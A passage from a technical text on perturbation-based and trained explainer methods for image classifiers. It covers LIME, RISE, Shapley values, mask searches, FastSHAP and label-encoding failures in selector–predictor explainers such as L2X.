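where $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for the altered photograph $z$, and $g(z')$ is the prediction from the list $z'$ of visible superpixels. The factor $\pi$ gives more influence to altered photographs that are close to the original $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 runs of the classifier in their timings, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. The LIME code that Petsiuk and colleagues used drew 1,000 samples.

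If the beak and the wing are the only superpixels, there are four possible versions of the photograph. When all four have equal influence on the fit (with a constant term), each part gets a weight of 0.4. If a version with one part hidden has half the influence of the original and the version with both hidden has a quarter, each weight is 0.27. If those influences are a tenth and a hundredth, each weight falls to 0.07, close to the zero that occlusion gives. The width $\sigma$ therefore determines how closely LIME's weights match occlusion's.

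None of these fits is exact, because no weighted sum can reproduce an either-or rule. The equal-influence version predicts a score of 1.1 for the full photograph, which is impossible for a probability. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit's error on the sampled photographs and showing it to the user. They also point out that a classifier might label sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels could explain.

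RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs neither superpixels nor a fitted model:

1. Draw a random 7 × 7 grid of ones and zeros, each with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photograph and cut out a randomly shifted 224 × 224 piece. This is the mask.
3. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which fades the hidden parts to black, and run the classifier.
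4. Repeat, then average all the masks, weighting each by the score it produced.

In symbols, the attribution of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb E[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable and avoids scattered single-pixel changes, which can sharply change a classifier's score for no visible reason. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. One of their photographs shows several sheep, but ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

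Covert shows that, apart from mask smoothing, RISE's attribution for a pixel is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. If each part of the bird is visible in half the masks, the beak and the wing each get 0.9, because the score is always 0.9 when either is visible. The sky gets 0.7, the average over all masks. A pixel that has no effect therefore gets the average score instead of zero, and only differences between pixels are meaningful. Rescaling the heatmap's colours hides this offset.

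### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages a region's effect over every combination of the other regions. Like the cost-sharing method in the discussion of integrated gradients, it introduces the parts one at a time and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

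$N$ is the set of all $M$ regions, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The bracket is the change in score when region $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings of all the regions in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

For the bird, only the order of the beak and the wing matters. Whichever comes first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. Each part therefore averages 0.4, the sky gets zero, and the attributions add up to the full rise of 0.8.

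These values are useful for dividing the rise fairly among the parts. As with integrated gradients, a part's share does not predict how the score will change when that part changes. Here, each part's share is 0.4, but revealing or hiding one part changes the score by either 0.8 or 0.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) relies on a 1985 theorem that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the score, regions with identical effects must get equal credit, and a region that always adds at least as much to the score in one classifier as in another must get at least as much credit in the first.

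Exact computation needs one run for every combination of visible regions. With 50 superpixels, that is more than $10^{15}$ runs. KernelSHAP estimates the values with a regression much like LIME's:

1. Run the classifier with every region visible and with every region hidden.
2. Draw random sets of visible regions, called coalitions, and run the classifier on each.
3. Fit a weighted sum to the scores, forcing it to match the two scores from step 1 exactly.

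The difference from LIME is in how much influence each sample has on the fit:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Here $|z'|$ is the number of visible regions. With 50 regions, the 50 coalitions with only one region visible have a total weight of 1, as do the 50 with only one hidden. The more than $10^{14}$ coalitions with half the regions visible have a total weight of only 0.08. KernelSHAP therefore depends most on nearly empty and nearly complete photographs, while LIME gives high weight only to nearly complete ones. In the bird example, the forced match leaves 0.8 to divide between two parts with identical scores, so each again gets 0.4.

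In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named attributions of this kind SHAP and compared the two weightings on decision trees. In a tree that used all ten of its inputs, LIME's weighting reversed the direction of some estimated effects. With the same number of runs, the regression estimated the Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over random orders did. The sampling must still be repeated for each photograph, which is why some networks are trained to predict Shapley values in one run.

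### Searching for one good mask

Instead of averaging over many combinations, a module can search for the one that best isolates the evidence. Fong and Vedaldi set up this search as two games. In the deletion game, the module looks for the smallest area whose removal makes the score collapse. In the preservation game, it looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high when everything else disappears. For deletion, the module minimises

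$$\lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the photograph stays as it is and 0 where the baseline replaces it. The first term measures the hidden area, and the second is the score of the altered photograph $\Phi(x;m)$.

On the bird, the deletion mask has to cover both the beak and the wing. The preservation mask keeps only the smaller of the two, because one is enough for a high score. Someone who saw only the preservation mask might conclude that the classifier ignores the other part.

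The search follows the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, for 300 steps in the standard setting, so it needs access to the classifier's gradients. Anyone who can run the classifier can check the result without gradients by applying the finished mask and seeing whether the score falls.

An unconstrained search can also find masks that exploit quirks of the classifier. In one photograph, the mask contained swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it lowered the score by adding sharp patterns to the sky without hiding the pole. Fong and Vedaldi made such masks less likely by using a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalising jagged shapes and shifting the mask slightly at random during the search. The resulting mask for a photograph of "chocolate sauce" marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They obscured each object by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier.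 They suggest that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars.

The setting $\lambda$ trades hidden area against score, which are different kinds of quantity. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that masks made with different settings are hard to compare. Their module fixes the visible area instead, finds the best smooth mask of that size, and then reports the smallest size that reaches a chosen score:

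$$a^*=\min\{a:\ \Phi(m_a\otimes x)\ge\Phi_0\}$$

In this formula, $\Phi$ is the classifier's score, $m_a$ is the best mask of area $a$, and $\Phi_0$ is usually the score of the original photograph. The experiments used six mask areas between 5% and 80% of the photograph, with 1,600 steps for each. Each of the 9,600 steps needs a forward and a backward pass.

By definition, no smaller mask would reach the chosen score. In practice, a gradient search can miss a better mask, and with six sizes the true minimum may lie between two of them. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. The rest of the scene may have counted against "porcupine", or the blur around the visible part may have helped, and the mask alone is not enough to determine which.

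### How the settings change the map

The baseline determines the score that remains when everything is hidden, which was 0.1 in the bird example. If the module blurs the hidden parts and a bird-like outline survives, that score might be 0.5 instead, and the Shapley values would drop from 0.4 to 0.2 each. If the classifier can still recognize the wing through the blur, the score never changes and both values are zero. Petsiuk and colleagues do observe that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

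A more elaborate method fills the hidden area with content that is plausible given the visible parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that this generally gives different Shapley values than filling the area without regard to the visible parts. For instance, a visible nest makes it likely that the hidden area contains a bird, so the nest would get credit even if the classifier's output doesn't depend on nests.

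The division into regions matters just as much. Suppose the superpixel algorithm cuts the wing into two halves and either half is enough for the classifier. The three interchangeable parts now get 0.27 each, so the wing's total rises from 0.4 to 0.53 and the beak's share falls to 0.27. If the classifier recognises the wing only when both halves are visible, the beak gets 0.53 and the two halves together get 0.27. The classifier responds to a whole beak or a whole wing in the same way in all these cases.

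In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue that the choice of unit deserves as much attention as the attribution rule. Their module replaces superpixels with shapes found by thresholding. At each brightness level, it collects the connected areas that are darker or brighter than that level and fills their holes. Any two shapes are either separate or nested. The module drops shapes that overlap too much with those already chosen, fills hidden shapes with mid-grey, and runs KernelSHAP with 1,024 coalitions. It then labels each shape by size and geometry, so the explanation can include a description such as "a large elongated structure" as well as a heatmap.

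The labels make it possible to compare explanations across photographs, which is hard with arbitrary superpixels, but they are not always right. On nearly 500 traffic signs, whose true shapes are known, the module found and correctly named 74% of the shapes.

Nesting also brings back the beak-or-wing problem in a new form. Suppose the module keeps a bird's eye as one shape and the whole head as another, and the classifier uses only the eye. The eye is visible whenever either shape is, so the two shapes get equal credit. The final heatmap gives each pixel the sum of the values of all shapes that contain it, so it marks the rest of the head at half the strength of the eye, although that area has no effect.

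Prabhakaran and colleagues also varied the settings on 200 images, half from ImageNet and half satellite photographs. They scored each version with a test that restores the top-ranked shapes first and measures how quickly the class score recovers. Raising the number of coalitions from 32 to 4,096 raised the result only from 0.871 to 0.875. Changing the size categories that guide the choice of shapes gave results between 0.737 and 0.898. Baselines gave results from 0.786 for black to 0.882 for the image's average colour. The average colour did worse than white, blur or noise on the reverse test, which removes the top-ranked shapes first, so neither test alone identifies the best baseline.

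On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP scored 0.876 on the restoring test, against 0.736 for KernelSHAP with superpixels. The test restored each method's own units, and a large shape can bring back more of the photograph in one step than a superpixel can, so the result is weaker evidence for shapes than it seems.

Too few samples make a map noisy even if the baseline and the regions are well chosen. With 100 RISE masks, a patch of sky in the bird image is visible in about 50, and its estimated value of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05. The gap between the sky and the beak is only 0.2, so patches of sky can differ noticeably by chance. With 8,000 masks, the error falls to about 0.005. In real photographs, many more regions affect the score. Petsiuk and colleagues still saw noisy maps at their full sample sizes, especially where objects varied in size.

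LIME has the same weakness, since two runs with different random samples can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation? (2019)* warns against overlooking the uncertainty in fitting LIME explanations. Average test scores like those for MorphoSHAP do not show how stable the map of a single photograph is. Repeating the explanation with new random samples checks this more directly.

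### Parts that work together

A module that gives each region a single number loses information that more samples cannot recover. For example, a second classifier might give "bird" a score of 0.9 if both the beak and the wing are visible and 0.1 otherwise.

| Classifier | Neither visible | One visible | Both visible | Occlusion, each part | Shapley value, each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
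| Both parts are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are identical, although only one of the classifiers tolerates a hidden beak. Occlusion gives the two classifiers different attributions, but those for the second add up to 1.6, twice the actual rise. The same difficulty arises with language classifiers. When Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a network classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", even though only the combination made the sentence positive.

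A quantity called the Harsanyi dividend measures what a group adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups:

$$d(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S)$$

For two parts, this is the score with both visible, minus the two scores with only one visible, plus the score with neither. It is negative when the parts can substitute for each other, as in the either-or classifier ($0.9-0.9-0.9+0.1=-0.8$), and positive when they depend on each other, as in the classifier that requires both parts ($0.9-0.1-0.1+0.1=+0.8$). One pair takes only four runs of the classifier, but 50 regions form 1,225 pairs and vastly more groups of three or more.

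Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use derivatives to find promising groups without trying them all. A set of pixels interacts, in their definition, if the classifier's function cannot be split into a sum of functions that each ignore one of the pixels. The module works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into regions with Segment Anything (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network. Within a region, start from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients attribution.
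2. Compute the second derivatives of the logit with respect to this pixel and each other pixel. They measure how changing one pixel alters the effect of changing the other.
3. Add the pixels whose second derivative exceeds a threshold, and continue from the new members until the set reaches its maximum size, 2,000 for ImageNet.
4. Build up to five such sets. Score each by drawing random subsets of its pixels, averaging the size of the gradient in each subset's direction along the path from the baseline to the photograph, and adding up the results.

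Computing a map this way takes 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet photograph, depending on the classifier, while integrated gradients takes at most a quarter of a second. Segmentation can also affect the score on a pixel-removal test. With ResNet, the score was 0.26 with SAM, 0.21 with a different segmentation method and 0.18 without segmentation, but with VGG it hardly changed.

H-Sets would probably miss the beak and the wing of the either-or classifier. Its threshold is positive, so it selects pixels that strengthen each other's effect, whereas substitutes have a negative second derivative. Saturation can also bring the second derivatives close to zero. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore use them only to find sets, but saturation can still make the search miss a set. The scores H-Sets gives these sets are never negative and include what pixels contribute individually, so even a set of pixels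 that did not interact could get a high score.

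## Networks trained to explain another network

Methods that hide parts of an image repeat the whole computation for every photograph. RISE, for example, runs ResNet-50 8,000 times to produce one map. Engineers can instead train an explainer network on many images in advance, and it then produces a map for a new photograph in one forward pass. But the map comes from a second network, which may have learned something other than what the classifier computes.

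### A network that draws masks

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network that takes a photograph and a class and returns a mask of the pixels to keep. Its training combines the deletion and preservation games of Fong and Vedaldi by minimising

$$-\log p_{\text{kept}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{rest}}^{\,\gamma}+\beta\cdot\text{area}+\delta\cdot\text{jaggedness}$$

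Here $p_{\text{kept}}$ is the classifier's probability for the chosen class when a baseline replaces all but the kept pixels, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is its probability when the mask is reversed. The last two terms penalise large masks and jagged ones, and the Greek letters are fixed settings.

When the network always received the correct class during training, it ignored that input and masked whatever object dominated the photograph. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases, which made an empty mask the right answer. They also varied the baseline so that the network wouldn't adapt to a particular one, using a blurred copy half the time and a random colour with noise the other half. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) drops the class input, because people often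 want explanations for images whose true class they don't know.

The trained network processes more than 100 photographs per second. Dabkowski and Gal also expect it to exploit fewer quirks of the classifier than a separate search for each photograph would, because a trick that works on one image is hard to generalize to 250,000 images. They concede that the network could still learn such tricks.

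The masks are sharp. For ResNet-50, boxes drawn around them failed to locate the labelled object in 36.7% of cases, close to the 34.3% failure rate of a network trained on labelled boxes. But the masking network contains its own frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, whichever classifier it explains. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which may be because the two classifiers rely on the same evidence or because their masking networks share these pretrained features.

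### The Explainer and its four loss terms

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, built a module called the Explainer, which outputs a mask for every class at once. During training, they merge the masks of all classes named in the image's labels into a target mask $m$, taking the highest value at each pixel. They merge the masks of all other classes into a non-target mask $n$. The loss has four terms:

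$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_c+\lambda_e\mathcal L_e+\lambda_a\mathcal L_a+\lambda_{tv}\mathcal L_{tv}$$

- The classification term $\mathcal L_c$ is small if the classifier, seeing only the pixels that $m$ keeps, gives high probabilities to the labelled classes and low ones to the rest.
- The entropy term is $\mathcal L_e=\frac1C\sum_c\tilde p_c\log\tilde p_c$, where $\tilde p_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ when it sees only the pixels that $m$ removes. It favours probabilities that are as even as possible, so the removed pixels should contain no evidence for any class.
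- The area term $\mathcal L_a$ adds up the average values of $m$ and $n$, and penalises the mask of a labelled class for falling outside a set range of sizes. Without this term, the Explainer could simply keep the whole photograph.
- The smoothness term $\mathcal L_{tv}$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in $m$ and $n$.

The masks differ clearly between classes. On photographs containing cats, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 73%. This fell to 61% when only the pixels in the cat mask were visible, and to 6% when only those in the dog mask were visible. When Stalder and colleagues trained the same architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the probability was 73% with the cat mask and 59% with the dog mask, so the dog masks still left most of the evidence for "cat" visible.

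The Explainer took 8 seconds to process 210 photographs, while RISE took 75 minutes and the extremal perturbations method of Fong and colleagues took almost six hours. Training the Explainer took up to 12 hours on this dataset and up to two days on COCO, a larger one.

The classification term compares the classifier's output with the image's true labels, not with the classifier's prediction for the whole photograph. Stalder and colleagues chose the true labels so that the Explainer would also learn masks for objects the classifier misses, and to avoid setting a threshold for what counts as a prediction. As a result, the maps may reflect what the classifier should have detected rather than what it did detect. If the classifier detects a bottle in a training photograph that has none, the bottle mask becomes part of $n$, which appears only in the area and smoothness terms. Training therefore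 pushes that mask towards blank, even though it should mark whatever misled the classifier.

Stalder and colleagues accept that training the Explainer on the classifier's predictions, rather than the true labels, might work better for a classifier with many false positives, but say that theirs made few on the training images. For one test photograph without a bottle, the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of more than 60%, and the Explainer also produced a strong bottle mask. But for photographs where the Explainer's strongest mask is not for the classifier's top class, they suggest that the Explainer "might have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier itself". If so, its masks for those photographs do not explain the classifier.

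Comparing the Explainer's masks with hand-drawn object outlines cannot show whether the masks mark what the classifier used, because a mask scores higher for covering the whole object even if the classifier used only part of it. The test is also weak, since with VGG-16 on COCO the Explainer labelled 69.9% of pixels correctly, while an entirely empty mask would get 70.4%.

### Predicting Shapley values

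KernelSHAP fits a new weighted sum for each photograph. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train one network, $\phi$, to output the weights for any photograph $x$ and class $y$. It minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(s)-v_{x,y}(\mathbf 0)-s^\top\phi(x,y;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a random coalition of visible regions, drawn with KernelSHAP's weighting, and $v_{x,y}(s)$ is the class score when only those regions are visible. Each training step works as follows:

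1. Draw a photograph, a class and a coalition.
2. Let the explainer network predict an attribution for every region.
3. Add up the attributions of the visible regions and compare the sum with the actual rise in score over a fully hidden photograph.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared difference.

Training the network doesn't require computing any Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network outputs exact Shapley values if its attributions must add up to the full rise in score and it reaches the lowest possible loss.

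That lowest loss is usually not zero. In the example where a beak or a wing is enough for "bird", revealing either part alone raises the score by 0.8, but each part's Shapley value is 0.4. Even a perfect explainer network would have a squared error of 0.16, so the loss alone doesn't show how accurate a trained network is.

To get a score for a partly hidden photograph, FastSHAP by default uses a surrogate, which is another network trained to reproduce the classifier's output for the complete photograph from a randomly masked copy:

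$$\min_\beta\ \mathbb E_{x,s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y\mid m(x,s);\beta)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the classifier's. The best possible surrogate outputs the classifier's average output over all photographs that share the visible pixels. Masked images are not out-of-distribution for the surrogate, because it trains on them. However, a nest can get credit even if the classifier ignores nests, as can also happen when a module fills hidden areas with plausible content. Jethani and colleagues say such attributions reflect the information a feature carries rather than the classifier's algebraic dependence on it. This is a drawback for someone looking for a shortcut, because anything that usually accompanies the shortcut can also get credit.

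FastSHAP explained 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 1,090 minutes. FastSHAP first needed 146 minutes of training, so it saves time from about the 135th photograph. On another dataset, CIFAR-10, training took 694 minutes, and FastSHAP saves time after around 1,500 images. Speed is no reason to prefer FastSHAP to gradient methods, since Grad-CAM explained the Imagenette photographs in 18 seconds and needs no training.

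On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match FastSHAP's accuracy. For images, Jethani and colleagues could not compute true Shapley values for comparison, so they relied on pixel-removal tests. They also did not force the image attributions to add up to the full rise in the model's output, so the proof of exactness does not cover the image networks.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, adapted the approach to transformers, which can leave out a patch by blocking all attention to its token. Without further training, the classifiers' outputs became unreliable as more patches disappeared, so Covert and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each classifier as a surrogate. The explainer, ViT Shapley, is another transformer, and it outputs attributions for all 196 patches. They prove that its average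 error satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\phi_{\text{ViT}}-\phi\rVert_2\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)}$$

where $H_{d-1}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}$ and $d$ is the number of patches. For 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is about 5.85. A loss 0.01 above the minimum would therefore mean an average error of at most 0.34, measured as the distance between the two lists of attributions. But $\mathcal L^*$, the loss of the exact Shapley values, is unknown in practice, like the 0.16 in the bird example before anyone works out the answer. The theorem supports the training method but gives no error figure for a finished explainer, and a small average could still hide a bad map for one photograph. More directly, Covert and colleagues found ViT Shapley about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 runs per photograph.

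This accuracy requires training large networks. According to *Gnothi Seauton* (2024), explaining a standard transformer with 86 million weights means fine-tuning a surrogate of the same size and then an explainer with 105 million. The paper's own module, AutoGnothi, leaves the classifier frozen and attaches a narrow side network that receives the classifier's intermediate results. Its explainer has only 2.4 million trainable weights and needs 77% less memory to train. On pixel-removal tests, it scored about as well as ViT Shapley.

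AutoGnothi produces the prediction and the explanation in a single run, and the paper calls the combined model self-interpretable. That term is misleading if it suggests a model like ProtoPNet, whose similarity scores determine its logits. AutoGnothi's classifier would give the same prediction without the side network.

### Training on the evaluation score

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) trains an explainer, AHA, directly on two common tests of attribution maps. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first and averages the class probability over the steps, so a low score is good. Insertion restores those pixels first, so a high score is good. Both scores depend on the order of the pixels, but sorting gives no useful gradient because a small change in an attribution usually leaves the order unchanged.

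AHA replaces the sort with a gradual version. It compares each attribution $a_i$ with evenly spaced target values $p_j$, one per rank, using the similarity $-(a_i-p_j)^2$. It then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of these similarities to produce a table of fractional ranks, in which a region might belong 70% to the top five. The module fades regions in and out by these fractions, runs the classifier, and passes the gradient back to the explainer. To discourage explanations that exploit single pixels, Schinagl and colleagues rank the squares of a grid whose size and position change at random.

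They tested AHA on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For the predicted class of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the results were:

| Module | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| TIS, which removes sets of tokens | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three further training steps on each image | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

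In a single pass, AHA comes close to a method that takes about 70 times as long. On a second transformer, ViT-B/32, TIS still scored slightly higher on insertion than AHA with its extra steps (0.609 to 0.608). AHA's good deletion and insertion scores are unsurprising, because it is trained to optimise them. Schinagl and colleagues report that other tests also favour AHA, and acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality.

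AHA's maps follow object outlines much more closely than maps made of 16 × 16 pixel patches. Some of that detail may not come from the classifier, because the explainer uses DINOv3, a frozen general-purpose vision network larger than the classifier. Training also averages the map over squares at least 8 pixels wide, so it hardly constrains finer detail.

### An answer hidden in the choice of pixels

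A different design, used by L2X and INVASE (both from 2018), trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole image as input and picks a few pixels, and a predictor predicts the label from those pixels alone. If the predictor is accurate, the selector seems to have found the important pixels.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to select one pixel from each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It reached 96.0% accuracy, although the brightness of one pixel isn't enough to identify the digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. For instance, it might always select one corner for a 3 and another for a 7, and the predictor would only need to learn which position stands for which digit.

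They prove that this is what the training objective rewards. Suppose the image determines its label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of pixels chosen. Then the best solution selects at most one pixel. The argument has three steps:

1. The selector sees the whole image, so it can work out the class.
2. It can give each class its own pixel position, from which the predictor recovers the label perfectly. MNIST has 784 positions for ten digits.
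3. Selecting more pixels cannot improve on perfect accuracy but raises the penalty.

Selecting no pixels can even encode one class. If labels are uncertain, combinations of pixels can also encode probabilities, since ten positions allow 1,024 combinations.

The lemma describes the optimum, which training may not reach. INVASE, for example, encoded less than L2X. Jethani and colleagues also chose each method's settings to select as few pixels as possible while keeping accuracy within 5% of a network that sees the whole image. This choice favours encoding. L2X might look better if it were allowed to select more pixels, but accuracy alone would not show whether its explanations had improved.

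A second lemma concerns features that matter only because they determine which other features are relevant. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, might make a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the scan or the X-ray and leave troponin out of the explanation, because the predictor can infer whether the level was abnormal from which image it receives. Jethani and colleagues prove that, when such a rule generates the labels and each branch of the rule uses its own set of features, the best solution omits the feature that determines the branch. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

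### Random masks as a remedy

The code works only because the predictor trains on the selector's choices. EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains a separate evaluator on random masks $r$, each of which keeps every pixel with probability one half:

$$\max_\eta\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathbb E_{r}\big[\log q(y\mid m(x,r);\eta)\big]$$

These masks don't depend on the image, so the positions of the visible pixels contain no information about the label. After training, the evaluator classifies the images using only the pixels the selector chose.

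REAL-X builds the same idea into the explainer. Its predictor trains on random masks, and its selector then looks for the smallest set of pixels from which that predictor does well. On MNIST, the accuracies were:

| Explainer | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The single pixels L2X selects are therefore barely more useful than guessing among ten digits. REAL-X did better partly because it showed more of each digit. It also selected the steering feature every time in the artificial datasets. On chest X-rays labelled as showing a normal or enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75% to 54% when measured with EVAL-X, and two radiologists ranked REAL-X's selections best for diagnosis. The radiologists' ranking is evidence of plausibility, while the EVAL-X scores test for encoding directly.

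### Which explainers are exposed

L2X and INVASE train the selector and predictor together, and nothing prevents the two from developing a code in which the choice of pixels signals the class. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes this problem as very common in jointly trained pairs. Dabkowski and Gal's network, Stalder and colleagues' Explainer and AHA train against a frozen classifier, which cannot learn a new code. Their masks can still exploit the classifier's existing responses, such as a reaction to the outline of the mask, and the masked images are out of distribution for the classifier. FastSHAP, ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi use surrogates that cannot learn the code either, because they are trained on random masks.

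The shape of a map can still reveal the class to another network trained on it. Covert and colleagues removed the patches that ViT Shapley ranked highest and retrained a classifier on what remained, as in the ROAR test. Accuracy fell less than with several other methods. When they also withheld the patches' positions from the retrained network, removing a few of ViT Shapley's top patches lowered accuracy fastest among the methods, so the pattern of missing patches had probably revealed the object. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) argues that ordinary saliency methods can also encode information, including in their maps' low scores.

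Maps made for one chosen class, including those from FastSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME, have a related problem. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out that these maps rank evidence against the class last, so a reader who sees only the top-ranked parts gets a one-sided selection. In their example, based on a hospital note, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission, but the chance appears to be 80% when the word "denies" is left out of "denies chest pain".

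If an explanation module receives the true label, the features it selects can predict that label better than the complete input does, which inflates the module's test scores. Giving it the predicted class instead prevents this on average, though a single explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. One proposed remedy is a version of FastSHAP that credits features for preserving the probabilities of all classes.

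### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define what these cases have in common. Let $x_v$ be the visible values and let $E_v$ record whether the explanation selected exactly the set $v$. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

In words, knowing that the module chose these pixels says something about the label beyond what the pixels themselves show.

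One experiment uses images made of four patches. The left half is blue or red, and each patch on the right shows a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower one does. An explanation that shows only the animal that determines the label is encoding, because the choice of patch depends on the colour, which the explanation doesn't show. If colours and animals are equally common and independent, an upper dog patch alone implies the label "dog" with a probability of 75%. A reader who knows how the patch was selected can infer that the colour was blue, which raises the probability to 100%.

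REAL-X fails here when it is restricted to one patch. Puli and colleagues found that in every image it selected the animal that determined the label and hid the colour. Random masks prevent a module from using patch position as an arbitrary code, but they cannot make it show two patches when its limit is one.

EVAL-X does not reliably detect the failure. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X score always goes to an explanation without encoding, but a limit on the explanation's size can make that score unattainable. In the patch experiment, the encoding explanation scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 of one without encoding that always showed the lower animal. Their test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information about the label in the choice of patches. This lowered the encoding explanation's score to −0.87 and left the other at −0.61. The penalty relies on probabilities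 estimated by additional networks, so errors in those estimates can distort the ranking.

Puli and colleagues also distinguish explaining data from explaining a model. A selector trained on true labels learns to pick pixels that predict what is in the image. To explain a classifier, it must be trained on the classifier's own outputs, including its mistakes. L2X's 96% accuracy on MNIST was measured against the true digits, so even without encoding, the pixels it selected would have explained the dataset rather than any particular classifier.

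## Modules that show what the classifier treats as typical of a class

A saliency map explains the classification of only one photograph, so a reader who wants to know whether a classifier associates goldfinches with yellow feathers or with thistles would have to compare many maps and guess what their bright regions have in common. Some modules show more directly what the classifier treats as typical of a class. They create images with a high class score, retrieve training photographs, measure the effect of a concept such as "striped", edit a photograph until its label changes, or describe the typical features in words.

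### Images created to maximise a score

The class images of Simonyan and colleagues, made by adjusting the pixels of a blank image, solve an optimisation problem:

$$I^*=\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

The second term penalises extreme pixel values.

The classifier almost entirely determines the image, so the image is good evidence of what can raise the logit. But the image is out of distribution, and its logit can be far higher than that of any photograph. The patterns that produce such a logit may matter little when the classifier processes an ordinary photograph of a goldfinch. The images are also hard to interpret because fragments of the object appear all over the frame.

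Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search over words instead of pixels and let an image generator supply realistic pictures:

1. Start with a sentence that contains blanks. BERT, a frozen language network, fills them in. A short list of adjustable numbers placed before the sentence steers its choice of words.
2. Stable Diffusion, a frozen image generator, draws a picture from the sentence.
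3. The classifier scores the picture. The gradient of the score runs back through the generator and BERT to the steering numbers, which are the only part that changes.
4. After many rounds, keep the pictures that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, and caption them. A vision-language model reads the captions and writes a report on what the class seems to depend on.

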